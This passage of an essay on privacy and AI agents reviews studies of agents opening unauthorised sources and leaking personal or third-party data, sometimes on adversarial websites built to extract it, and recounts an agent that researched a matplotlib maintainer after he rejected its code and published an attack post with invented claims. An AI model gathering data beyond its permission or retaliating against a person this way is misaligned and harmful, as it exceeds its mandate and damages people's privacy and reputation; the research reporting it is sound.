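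The agent may need the missing field to submit the form, but it doesn't have permission to use the source. It could leave the field blank or ask the user, but *GapLeak* describes a three-stage process that begins when the agent opens H instead, which the paper calls source escalation.

Context accumulation follows, because every page the agent opens stays in its working context. An agent that looks for the order number in the address book picks up the names, phone numbers and postal addresses of relatives and of people who have received gifts. If one of five sources contains the number and the agent opens them in random order, it will open

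(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3

sources on average, two of them for nothing. A real agent can do better by reading the page titles, but even the right page lists other orders. By the time it finds the number, the agent may have gathered facts about the shopper and several relatives without having sent anything to anyone.

In the last stage, guidance-amplified disclosure, the website prompts the agent to disclose this material. For example, it displays a hint beside an optional field that a household member's contact details might help with follow-up. The agent already has these details, so it enters them.

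The website in this study is adversarial. Its operator chooses the fields and writes the guidance to obtain more data, although the page contains no hidden instructions and nothing telling the agent to abandon its task. The main results therefore show what agents reveal on a site designed to extract data, which may be more than they reveal on ordinary websites.

### How much the agents disclosed

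The researchers built forms for four domains: job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake. They tested three agent frameworks, BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E, with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had to use a substitute for the Gemini models in DoBrowser, and one model did not work in Agent-E. They ran each combination ten times on invented personal data.

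When a field was missing and the website was manipulative, the average unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. This is not a share of runs. It averages two scores for completed tasks, 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for data about third parties, such as referees, travel companions and relatives. The score for the user's own data is the mean of breadth, B, the share of sensitive categories disclosed, and severity, V, the same share weighted by sensitivity:

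(B + V) / 2

The travel form has five categories, whose weights add up to 18. An agent that disclosed only payment details, which have a weight of 5, would score (1/5 + 5/18) / 2, or about 24%. The third-party score is the share of a fixed list of details about other people that the agent disclosed.

Scores varied widely around the average. On the travel form, DoBrowser scored 79.2% for the user's own data and Agent-E scored 0%, but Agent-E completed only a tenth of its travel tasks.

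*GapLeak* calls the missing field the main driver of disclosure, but the results only partly support this. On product returns, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for the user's own data rose from 0% when the user had supplied everything to 58.1% when a field was missing. On travel bookings, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing. On job applications, three models invented an email address in every run instead of looking for the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 opened at least 74% of the sensitive account pages for a product return whether or not they needed anything there.

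How far the agents exceeded their authority is also debatable. The prompt told them to "start with" a summary among the user's materials, which a reasonable assistant could take as permission to consult the rest. But ambiguity can't fully explain their behaviour, because they still opened sensitive records when explicit instructions restricted them to permitted sources, although they then disclosed nothing unauthorised on the medical forms.

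The study reports no runs in which an honest website requested missing information, which would be the closest match to Owen's dinner. When an honest website requested only what the user had supplied, the agents completed 83.3% of tasks without unauthorised disclosure. But when they had the full materials instead of a summary, some filled in other people's details even on honest forms, where an optional box for a family contact was enough to prompt disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed 82% of the listed third-party details on the travel form, and five of the six models disclosed all of them on the medical form.

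### What other studies count as unneeded

*GapLeak* uses the form to determine what a task requires the agent to know. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) relied on human annotators, who wrote requests and storylines for 246 tasks on copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. The annotators planted sensitive facts that the requests didn't need, such as a colleague's upcoming absence in a chat about a code change. A run counted as a leak if the agent typed such a fact. Leakage ranged from about 10% of tasks for an early Claude agent to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Leaks occurred mainly when agents wrote long texts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding to a wishlist.

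Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that models are far more careful when asked whether sharing a fact is acceptable than when they carry out the task. That comparison seems to contain an error, because its scores for carrying out the task match the paper's task-completion rates instead of its privacy rates. With the privacy rates, GPT-4o mini still falls from 89% when asked to 54% when carrying out the task, but GPT-4 Turbo barely changes and both Llama models do better when carrying out the task.

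*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave each invented shopper ten attributes, sorted by hand into those relevant to the task and those irrelevant to it, and ran agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay websites. For instance, an agent looking for affordable glucose test strips needed to know that the user had type 2 diabetes, but not that the user was divorced or had $1,000 a month. The study counted attributes revealed through clicks as well as text, since the shop can record both. On Amazon, GPT-4o in Browser-Use explicitly revealed irrelevant attributes 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typing.

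These counts depend on debatable decisions about which details are relevant to a task. Knowing a person's monthly income helps an agent search for something affordable, even if it isn't essential. In another task, a preference for Bluetooth counted as irrelevant, so clicking a Bluetooth filter added as much to the total as a click that revealed a divorce.

Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. Those facts apparently made the agents do worse, whereas an ideal agent would have ignored them. This weakens the case for giving these agents every fact that might help. The size of the gain is uncertain because Browser-Use's agents reported their own success. In AutoGen, where a separate model judged success, the gain was at most 7.4 points.

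Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, tested five models on 300 tasks in ten imitation Android apps. They penalised agents for requesting access to data the task didn't require, for re-entering contact details in promotional boxes, and for filling in optional personal fields. The apps recorded every entry, even if the agent never submitted the form. Filling in optional fields was the most persistent failure. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of tasks, but only 47.2% with a privacy score of at least 0.7 out of 1.

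Equating "unneeded" with "optional" makes the measure precise, but it lets the form's designer decide what is necessary. If a shop made date of birth mandatory, an agent that supplied it would pass. *GapLeak* partly avoids this problem by using an honest version of the form as its standard.

These three studies score what agents enter or click, mostly information about the agents' own users, so they would miss most of Judith's profile. *PrivacyPeek* instead checks what tools return to the agent. Across 1,182 invented cases, agents took in out-of-scope data at rates ranging from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally took in more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten models. Every case included out-of-scope data that was easy to reach, so these figures don't show how often agents read too much in everyday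 use.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, distinguish taking too much within a relevant workflow, such as retaining Pieter's name from the fundraising page, from opening sources outside the task, such as her employer's staff records. They tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks without an adversary and found that successful runs often involved unnecessary access, so completing a task is poor evidence that the agent needed what it read.

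### A landlord, a first date and a news story

Suppose a student asks an agent to check a landlord before she pays a deposit. If the task is to pay, the agent needs no facts about the landlord's life, because the bank would transfer the money without them. If the task is to check him, the agent needs to know whether he is allowed to let the flat and whether the bank account is his. *PrivacyPeek* excludes facts that only confirm something, but the student asked the agent for confirmation.

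A looser standard, under which the agent may look for anything helpful, would allow too much. The landlord's divorce might force him to sell the flat, so knowing about it would help the student. But it still seems wrong for the agent to look for this information, because doing so would add little to the student's protection and intrude a good deal on the landlord. A test of helpfulness therefore needs to include the harm to the data subject, as the value of a search did in Owen's case.

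A safety check before a first date is harder, because no search can prove that someone is harmless. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of dates are dangerous and that each independent source would reveal a dangerous person half the time. After *n* searches that find nothing, the remaining risk is

0.01 × 0.5^n / (0.01 × 0.5^n + 0.99)

This gives about 0.50% after one search, 0.25% after two and 0.13% after three. Each search helps about half as much as the one before, while the intrusion may stay the same or grow. That is a reason to confirm the person's identity, look for public records of violence and then stop. The user's safety justifies much more searching than a dinner booking does, but it doesn't justify listing the person's former partners or estimating their salary.

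Journalists have the best case for keeping facts that might be useful. In its account of a 2021 draft code for British journalists, the law firm RPC notes that they may find it hard to know when or whether information will matter. A reporter investigating contracts may need a minister's old company records months before their importance becomes clear. British law exempts journalism from parts of data protection law under certain conditions. One of these, according to a UK government memorandum, is a reasonable belief that publication is in the public interest. The journalist has to hold that belief, so an agent working for one needs to be told whom the investigation covers. A broad search about the minister doesn't justify keeping facts about the minister's children.

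### When nobody can list the facts in advance

These cases support a wider objection that nobody can say beforehand what an open-ended task will require. The experiments don't answer it, because the researchers chose tasks with known requirements and fixed the permitted data in advance. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that workplaces let the person responsible for a workflow set the limits with a privacy reviewer or another expert, and that they refer doubtful items to a person. Owen has no privacy reviewer, and he doesn't know where his assistant will find information about Judith's diet.

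The ICO lists defining purposes too broadly, to allow for open-ended tasks, among the risks of agents. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the regulator recommends defining a purpose at each stage and not processing personal data "just because" it may be useful someday. For the dinner, the assistant would find out what Judith eats in one stage and check that the page is about her in another. For the check, it needs to know her employer but not her district, and it no longer needs the newspaper report once the check is finished.

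This works only if the purposes are narrow enough to make it clear when a stage is over. An agent that sets its own purposes could write "learn more about Judith" and use that to justify reading every page. Even with narrow stages, an agent can still build a profile if it keeps what it found at each one.

The objection succeeds against a fixed list of permitted facts, but it doesn't justify keeping Pieter's name in case he comes to dinner. If he does, Owen can ask what he eats, or the assistant can search then. Looking up a fact later takes the user so little effort that there is less reason to store it in advance. A journalist may have to save a page before someone deletes it, but Owen's assistant has no comparable reason to keep a file on Judith.

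## How profiles grow across tasks and across agents

An agent can keep only what each task needs and still end up with a profile. Suppose Judith plans several trips to Bristol, and Owen's assistant helps with all of them. For a restaurant booking in March, it notes that she is avoiding soft cheese. For a flight booking in April, it notes that she can't fly after mid-June. For a project plan in May, it notes that she will be away from July to November. Each note is strictly necessary for its task, but anyone who read all three would probably conclude that Judith is pregnant.

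A reviewer who checked each of these tasks separately would have been right to approve them all. Real reviewers and filters also make mistakes, and even rare mistakes add up over many tasks.

### Small risks over many tasks

If each task independently carries a 0.5% chance of an inappropriate disclosure, the chance of at least one in 40 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. After 200 tasks it is about 63%.

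The 18% figure assumes that tasks fail independently, which is a simplification. The same model reads the same notes each time, so if it discloses a fact once, it is likely to do so again. If all 40 tasks failed together or not at all, the chance of at least one disclosure would stay at 0.5%. If at most one task could fail, the chance would be 40 × 0.5% = 20%, so 18% is close to the worst case for a fixed risk. But the risk per task may rise, because an agent with a growing memory has more to disclose. If it rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the 40 tasks, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 33%.

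### What GPT-5 revealed over 40 tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how such disclosures accumulate when a model has a long memory of its user. The researchers tested models on ten invented people. For each person, a language model took three life events, such as a promotion or an affair, and wrote up to seven facts about each event in each of nine areas, such as health, money and housing. The finished profiles had about 147 facts each. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each asking for a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan application to a bank officer.

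To decide which facts belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of person: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They scored a fact only if all three gave the same answer, either that the message needed it or that the message should leave it out. The violations they counted would therefore bother even someone who cares little about privacy, at least as GPT-5 simulates such a person. The model under test then received all the facts and wrote the message, and another model checked what the message revealed.

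Of the facts that GPT-5 should have withheld from at least one recipient, it had wrongly revealed 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every prompt five times, the share reached 25.1%. One of the tested models revealed a tenant's suspended nursing licence to the landlord in a message about a lease.

These figures don't follow the simple formula. Forty tasks that each revealed 0.1% of the facts could reveal at most 4% in total, so the first task must have revealed less than most. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each round of 40 tasks, five rounds would have revealed about 40% of them (1 − 0.904^5). The measured 25% suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while many never leaked.

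Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested the effect of memory size. Using five profiles, they kept the facts that the tasks needed and gradually added unneeded ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but its messages included no more of the needed facts than before.

The models wrote only single messages, without tools, and GPT-5 was graded on labels it had produced itself. The result also dates from November 2025, and GPT-5 has had several successors, though newer models don't necessarily disclose less. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reused the benchmark and found that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can make it disclose private details unprompted, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

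*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. When the researchers had Gemini send emails, 31.9% of the responses gave the recipient a stored fact that the prompt was designed to draw out, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Neither study repeated the 40-task count on a newer model, which leaves open whether violations now accumulate more slowly.

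### Secrets that no single session contains

The notes about Judith's trips pose a different problem, because none of them contains anything a filter should have stopped. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 invented cases of this kind. In a typical one, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. In each case, validator models had to be able to recover the secret from the whole history but not from any single session.

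The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list. They counted a case as a disclosure if the agent stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the agent disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the model could read the full history and zero when it had no history. The tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, so the rates may not carry over to leading assistants.

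In a further test, Yang and colleagues replaced the shared names and code prefixes that tied records to the same person. Without these links, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, in cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. A filter that looked only for sensitive words would have treated the original and altered records alike.

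### What memories hold about other people

In all of these tests, the person exposed is the user. Researchers know much less about the exposure of people like Judith, who appear in someone else's memory.

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed 12,112 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users who donated their data. Of these entries, 703 (5.8%) contained identifying information about someone other than the user, such as children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of ex-partners. They came from 205 users, more than one in four. GPT-5 did the labelling, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, so the percentages may be imprecise.

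Users rarely asked ChatGPT to remember any of this. Garimella found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6% of entries, and Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found 4% in a smaller collection. Saved entries can also reveal more than the original remarks. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report that ChatGPT's memory tends to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Similarly, a remark that Judith skipped the bread could become a note that she has coeliac disease.

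Garimella counted entries, not the people they describe, so ten entries could describe one colleague or ten. The entries also come from conversations, in which users mostly typed what they already knew. An agent that reads mail and searches the web can add facts about Judith that Owen never knew. Jarin and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave their test accounts only the user's own information. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a third party's profile grows in an agent's memory, or how much of it comes from the agent's own searches.

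Separate entries may also become less important as memory systems combine information themselves, instead of leaving that to whoever reads the entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer memory system for ChatGPT that combines information from many conversations in the background. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, users can view and correct a summary sorted into categories such as work and travel.

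### Harmless answers from several agents

A profile can also form without any long-term memory, when one agent questions several others. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied this in 119 scenarios where each agent held one table of harmless-looking data. In one example, one table matched customer numbers to names, another listed purchases and a third listed insurance claims. The questioning agent learned that a customer called John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition. It could then infer that John was checking himself for heart trouble, which none of the tables recorded.

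The questioner received a correct plan in advance, so the results approximate the most it could extract, not what it would find on its own. Each target required combining several answers. Some targets were sensitive, like John's worries about his heart, and others were harmless. Patil and colleagues tried several defences. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive targets that the questioner failed to infer, and the second is the share of harmless targets that it inferred correctly.

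| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent considers only its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Each agent estimates what the questioner already knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Each agent votes several times on its own answer, and one "no" blocks it | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| The agents share their question histories and vote, and one "no" blocks the answer | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

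When agents running on Qwen or Gemini considered only their own data, the questioner succeeded exactly as often with sensitive targets as with harmless ones. Having agents estimate what the questioner knew stopped most of the sensitive inferences, but it also reduced success with harmless targets by 12 points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.

Sharing histories avoided that loss. But the shared vote succeeded in only 53% to 62% of scenario pairs under a stricter measure, which requires that the questioner get the harmless fact and not the sensitive one.

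All the defences except the first also relied on a list of combinations that the agents should protect. Someone had to think of those combinations beforehand, and nobody planning Judith's meals and flights would have thought to list soft cheese. Writing privacy norms as logical rules raises the same difficulty.

The questioner in Patil and colleagues' study was also trying to learn a secret. They didn't test one that learns a sensitive fact by accident, as Owen's assistant might if it asked the canteen's agent about meals, the travel agency's agent about flights and the personnel department's agent about absences. A defence that looks for suspicious intent would have little to detect in those questions.

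### Who can see the total

When one agent compiles a profile within a single task, the whole profile is in its context, so the agent could in principle notice it. Over many tasks, the profile builds up in persistent memory, and an agent that retrieves only a few notes at a time may never have them all in context at once.

The company that runs the assistant can usually see everything in the memory, but searching it for profiles of third parties would invade users' privacy. Owen can see less. Jarin and colleagues found that the memory pages open to users left out, on average, about 20% of what the assistants had stored. All five assistants also disclosed some facts after the researchers had deleted the memory and chat history, so Owen couldn't be sure that he had removed everything about Judith.

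When several agents answer questions, the recipient sees all the answers, while each sender sees only its own. If one company runs all the agents, it may be able to see all the answers too. If the facts stay with different companies and no one has asked for them, nobody sees them together. These scattered facts aren't an incidental profile under the definition used here, but none of the companies could tell how close they were to becoming one.

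Shared question histories let the answering agents see what the questioner has learned, but they also create another copy of that information. To protect John, the agents would have to pool the answers about his purchases and insurance claims, and the shared history would then contain much of the profile it was meant to prevent.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the risks in their survey, leaks from combining information and leaks across sessions are the least protected against. They also found no benchmark that follows an agent through all its sources of data under a single privacy policy. Developers can therefore test the parts of a system without learning whether the whole system stays within any privacy limit.

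### Keeping memories separate

Agents could keep a separate memory for each task or user so that nothing accumulates, and there is good evidence that this reduces disclosure. When Yang and colleagues let the model see only the first record retrieved from memory, complete disclosures disappeared in both memory systems they examined closely. But the task completion rate also fell, from 20.1% to 13.2% with one system and from 18.1% to 16.0% with the other.

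*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off in 265 workplace scenarios where a team shares its agents. In one kind of scenario, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task could be solved without violating privacy, yet every design that reduced violations also reduced usefulness. Dividing the data among agents helped largely because the agents then shared less information overall, including information their colleagues needed.

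The loss may be smaller in ordinary conversation. In simulated chats, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that a short instruction not to state or presuppose personal details reduced leakage to about the level without memory, with little loss of quality. Yang and colleagues got less consistent results from a privacy instruction, which roughly halved disclosure with one memory system and made almost no difference with another. Such instructions affect what an agent says but don't remove its stored notes.

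Keeping details from one task out of another can also improve the work. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that the developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay because he had previously mentioned being there.

For Judith, separate memories would have kept the notes about cheese, flights and absence apart with almost no drawback, since none of those tasks needed the others' notes. They would not have prevented the profile from the original dinner, which the assistant compiled within a single task. If the assistant forgot her diet after every visit, it might search for her again each time and find the same pages. Carrying over only "no meat, no gluten" would avoid most of that, but the assistant would have to separate those four words from everything else it had read.

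## Whether a profile that nobody reads wrongs anyone

Suppose nobody ever opens the file on Judith. Owen reads only his two-line message, and the note and the trace stay on servers where no engineer has a reason to look. Many people would say Judith has nothing to complain about, because no human knows more about her than before.

The American judge Richard Posner defended a similar view in a 2005 newspaper article about intelligence agencies that search phone calls and emails by computer. He argued that these searches don't invade privacy, because a computer "is not a sentient being", and that they even protect privacy by keeping most messages from human readers. Owen could make the same argument about his assistant, which read the church newsletter for him.

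### Access, control and power

Posner's view fits an access account of privacy, which holds that people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them. The philosopher Kevin Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning to find a stranger holding it. If the stranger hasn't opened it, Macnish has reason to worry but has lost no privacy. He draws the same conclusion about messages that an intelligence agency stores and nobody reads, though he thinks storing them may be wrong for other reasons.

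On a control account, people lose privacy when they no longer control who can learn about them. Macnish would then have lost some privacy as soon as the stranger picked up the diary, because the stranger could now decide whether anyone read it. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected to this kind of account in 1975. If her neighbour invents a device for looking through walls, she loses control over who can look at her, but he doesn't violate her right to privacy until he points it at her house.

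A third view is that exposure to someone else's power is bad in itself. In 1995 the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman compared a planned system for tracking cars on American highways to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell and the inmates couldn't tell when he was looking. Other drivers can see any single journey, but the system would have made all of a person's journeys visible from one point. Reiman thought that people in this position are open to pressure and may come to think and act differently, even if nobody is watching.

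Later writers, such as the legal scholar Andrew Roberts, connect this to the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Similarly, a company that holds a file on Judith has power over her even if it never opens the file. Republicans count only unchecked power, in reply to the objection that everyone is exposed to some power, since any neighbour could attack with a kitchen knife. Judith's complaint would then depend on whether anything stops the company from reading the file whenever it likes.

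### The argument that nobody was wronged

Owen's defence can be set out in steps.

1. Judith loses privacy only if someone learns something about her.
2. Only people can learn something in the relevant sense.
3. No person read what the assistant collected.
4. Therefore Judith lost no privacy.
5. If the collection neither cost Judith privacy nor harmed her, it did not wrong her.
6. The collection did not harm her.
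7. Therefore it did not wrong her.

The argument is valid, but how good its premises are depends on what happens after the dinner. In one version, the software deletes the trace and the note as soon as the assistant has booked the table. In another, it keeps the trace and nobody opens it. In a third, Owen later asks the assistant to suggest colleagues for a trade fair on a Saturday. The assistant reads its note and leaves Judith out, because many Adventists don't work on Saturdays. Judith would have liked to go, and nobody tells her she was a candidate.

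The third premise may not hold in either version. In the first, the search company still has the assistant's query about Judith's allergies. In the second, the premise holds only until someone opens the trace. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases in which somebody found a new use for existing records. The University of Melbourne used location data from its Wi-Fi network as evidence against students who had attended protests. A media organisation bought app data from a broker, matched it to a Wisconsin priest's phone and found that he had visited gay bars, which led to his resignation.

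The sixth premise is false in the trade fair version, since Judith missed a trip she wanted, and no human had to read the note for that to happen. It is hard to name any harm in the first version. Whether there is one in the second depends on whether a risk is itself a harm.

The fifth premise holds only if nobody can wrong a person without harming her or taking away her privacy. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives a well-known counterexample to the idea that all wrongs are harms. A man lets himself into a stranger's house while she is out, sleeps in her bed and leaves no mark. She is no worse off and may never find out, but he has still wronged her. The comparison with Judith is imperfect because the house belonged to the stranger, while the newsletter was open to everyone. The example helps Judith's case only if she was already entitled not to have a colleague's software look up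 her religion, as contextual integrity suggests she was.

The first premise is the one on which the accounts of privacy divide:

| Account | Everything deleted | Trace kept but unopened | Note used for the trade fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, if only people can be readers | No loss | No loss | No loss of privacy, only of the trip |
| Access, if an agent can be a reader | A loss when the assistant read the pages | The same loss | A further loss when it read the note |
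| Control | A loss that largely ends with the deletion | A loss for as long as the trace exists | A loss with a visible result |
| Exposure to power | Very little | Depends on who may open the trace | Judith felt the effect of the power |

### Whether an agent counts as a reader

The first two rows of the table differ over the second premise. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, call it weak access when anything at all acquires personal information, as a street camera does. Strong access also requires that someone perceive or understand the information. (Macnish goes further and denies that a camera's recording is access of any kind.)

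Register and colleagues discuss two views of what strong access requires. On one view, the observer must understand what the information means, while on the other, conscious experience is enough. They leave open whether AI agents have strong access, but think agents could meet the first standard relatively soon, even without being conscious.

Owen's assistant arguably already meets that standard. It inferred from a thank-you note in a newsletter that Judith might not eat meat, and it used that in its search. If understanding a text means drawing sensible conclusions from it and acting on them, the assistant understood the newsletter. Anyone who thinks understanding requires experience will disagree, and this example can't settle that disagreement.

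Much of the privacy question doesn't depend on whether the agent has a mind. People dislike being read partly because the reader may think less of them and partly because the reader may treat them differently. The first worry probably does require a reader with a mind. Few people object to undressing in front of a cat, for example, because it won't judge them. The second worry requires only that the agent's choices vary with the information it holds, so an agent that acts on a fact has, for this purpose, read it. Judith lost her place at the trade fair because the agent acted on the word "Adventist", whether or not it understood the word.

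Posner's point has some merit, however. Register and colleagues suggest that a patient might tell an AI therapist things without fear of judgement, and that two people's assistants could arrange a meeting without passing on sensitive details to either person. Judith might well prefer to have Owen's software read about her coeliac disease if that meant Owen didn't find out. But the advantage lasts only if the software uses the fact for the meal and nobody can retrieve it afterwards. The defence therefore works best for an assistant that deletes what it read, which is also when Judith has least to complain about.

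### The case of Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent collected facts about Scott Shambaugh and published an attack on him, perhaps before any human had seen what it found. Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. He helps decide which changes to accept. He told the story in a series of blog posts that began with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The maintainers had been struggling with poor contributions written by AI, so they required that any new code involve a human who understood the change.

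An account called MJ Rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster one. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the proposal, saying the task was for human contributors. In a follow-up post, he explained that he had prepared this small job so that beginners could learn from it. The maintainers later concluded that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

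The agent then looked into Shambaugh. Its public log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists commands under the heading "Research the target". One retrieved his GitHub profile, and another searched for everything he had submitted to matplotlib. The agent found at least seven accepted changes by Shambaugh of the same kind as its own. One of them had made some code 25% faster, while the agent measured a 36% speedup from its rejected change.

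The agent used this to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy in a post of about 1,100 words on its website, which it linked from the closed proposal. It attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of being replaced. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as facts and searched the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". The logged commands cover only GitHub, so they don't show what else it found. The agent recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

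Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later retracted the article. The agent published an apology but left the original post online. Shambaugh wondered what would happen if a future employer's AI tool found the post while reviewing his application.

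The operator came forward anonymously later that month. The operator's statement, reproduced on The Shamblog, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was instructed to find and fix bugs and blog about the work. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology and notes that the agent kept running for six days after the post.

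The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It also had a rule against leaking anything private, but nearly everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh's record on GitHub was public, so the agent could use it against him without breaking that rule.

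Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Activity data on The Shamblog show that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence against a human impostor, but an operator could still have prompted the attack with a single instruction shortly before the post. Willison (2026) wrote that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

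Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to a target whether the operator ordered the attack, but it matters for the argument about unread profiles. If the operator told the truth, the task was to repair software, nobody had asked for a file on Shambaugh, and no human read the collected facts before the agent used them to attack him. If the operator ordered the attack, this was deliberate profiling with a new tool.

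### Sorting the harms

In "Privacy Harms" (2022), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological and relationship harms, as well as discrimination and harms to autonomy. A profile can cause these harms in several ways, only one of which always involves someone reading the profile and learning something from it.

| How the harm arises | Kinds of harm | Example | Human reader needed? |
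|---|---|---|---|
| Use against the person | Discrimination, economic loss, loss of autonomy | The assistant leaves Judith off the list for the trade fair | No |
| Disclosure | Harm to reputation or relationships, distress, physical danger | An engineer who knows Judith finds her illness in the trace | Yes |
| Error | Economic or reputational harm, among others | The note says Judith is an Adventist, but the newsletter meant a different Judith | No |
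| Changed behaviour | Loss of autonomy | Judith stops writing about her illness online | No, but she must suspect that someone or something is collecting |

The harm in Shambaugh's case came mainly from how the agent used information about him and from its errors. It revealed little that was secret, but its post arranged public facts into an accusation and added false claims, which are also common in AI-written dossiers. Shambaugh told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he didn't consider the post libellous and that it hadn't bothered him personally. He was bothered that others might believe it, and by what such agents could do next. Someone without his advantages would probably have fared worse. He recognised almost immediately that the author was an agent, had already removed his details from data brokers, and could spend hours that day drafting a reply,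 which he published the next day.

Changed behaviour differs from the other harms because it depends on what people believe about profiles. Judith won't hold back because of a file she never suspects. But if it becomes well known that colleagues' assistants read fundraising pages, people will write less on those pages, including people no agent has ever looked up. Register and colleagues add that agents could bring this effect into homes and workplaces where people used to be unobserved. This harm therefore comes more from the practice of compiling profiles than from any particular file.

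The harm is also hard to measure. Veitch and colleagues collected 257 privacy incidents from news published in 2024 and generally included a case only if the article reported a harm. The exception was mass surveillance, which they counted as a harm in itself because its effects are often things people refrain from doing. That choice is sensible, but their sample can't show how large those effects are. It also can't show how often a privacy violation harms nobody, since most such cases would have been left out.

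### Whether risk is a harm

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the unopened trace has harmed Judith. It might harm her one day, the sceptic says, but the risk alone leaves her no worse off, just as a speeding driver who misses a pedestrian leaves the pedestrian unharmed. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent only 1,853 of their files to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 people had suffered no concrete harm for which they could claim damages, and compared their files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

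Citron and Solove had answered in a 2018 article on data breaches that risk does harm in the present. People who learn that their data are exposed worry and spend time and money on precautions. This is true of many breaches, but it doesn't apply to Judith, who has never heard of the trace. It would also imply that the harm comes from telling her about the trace.

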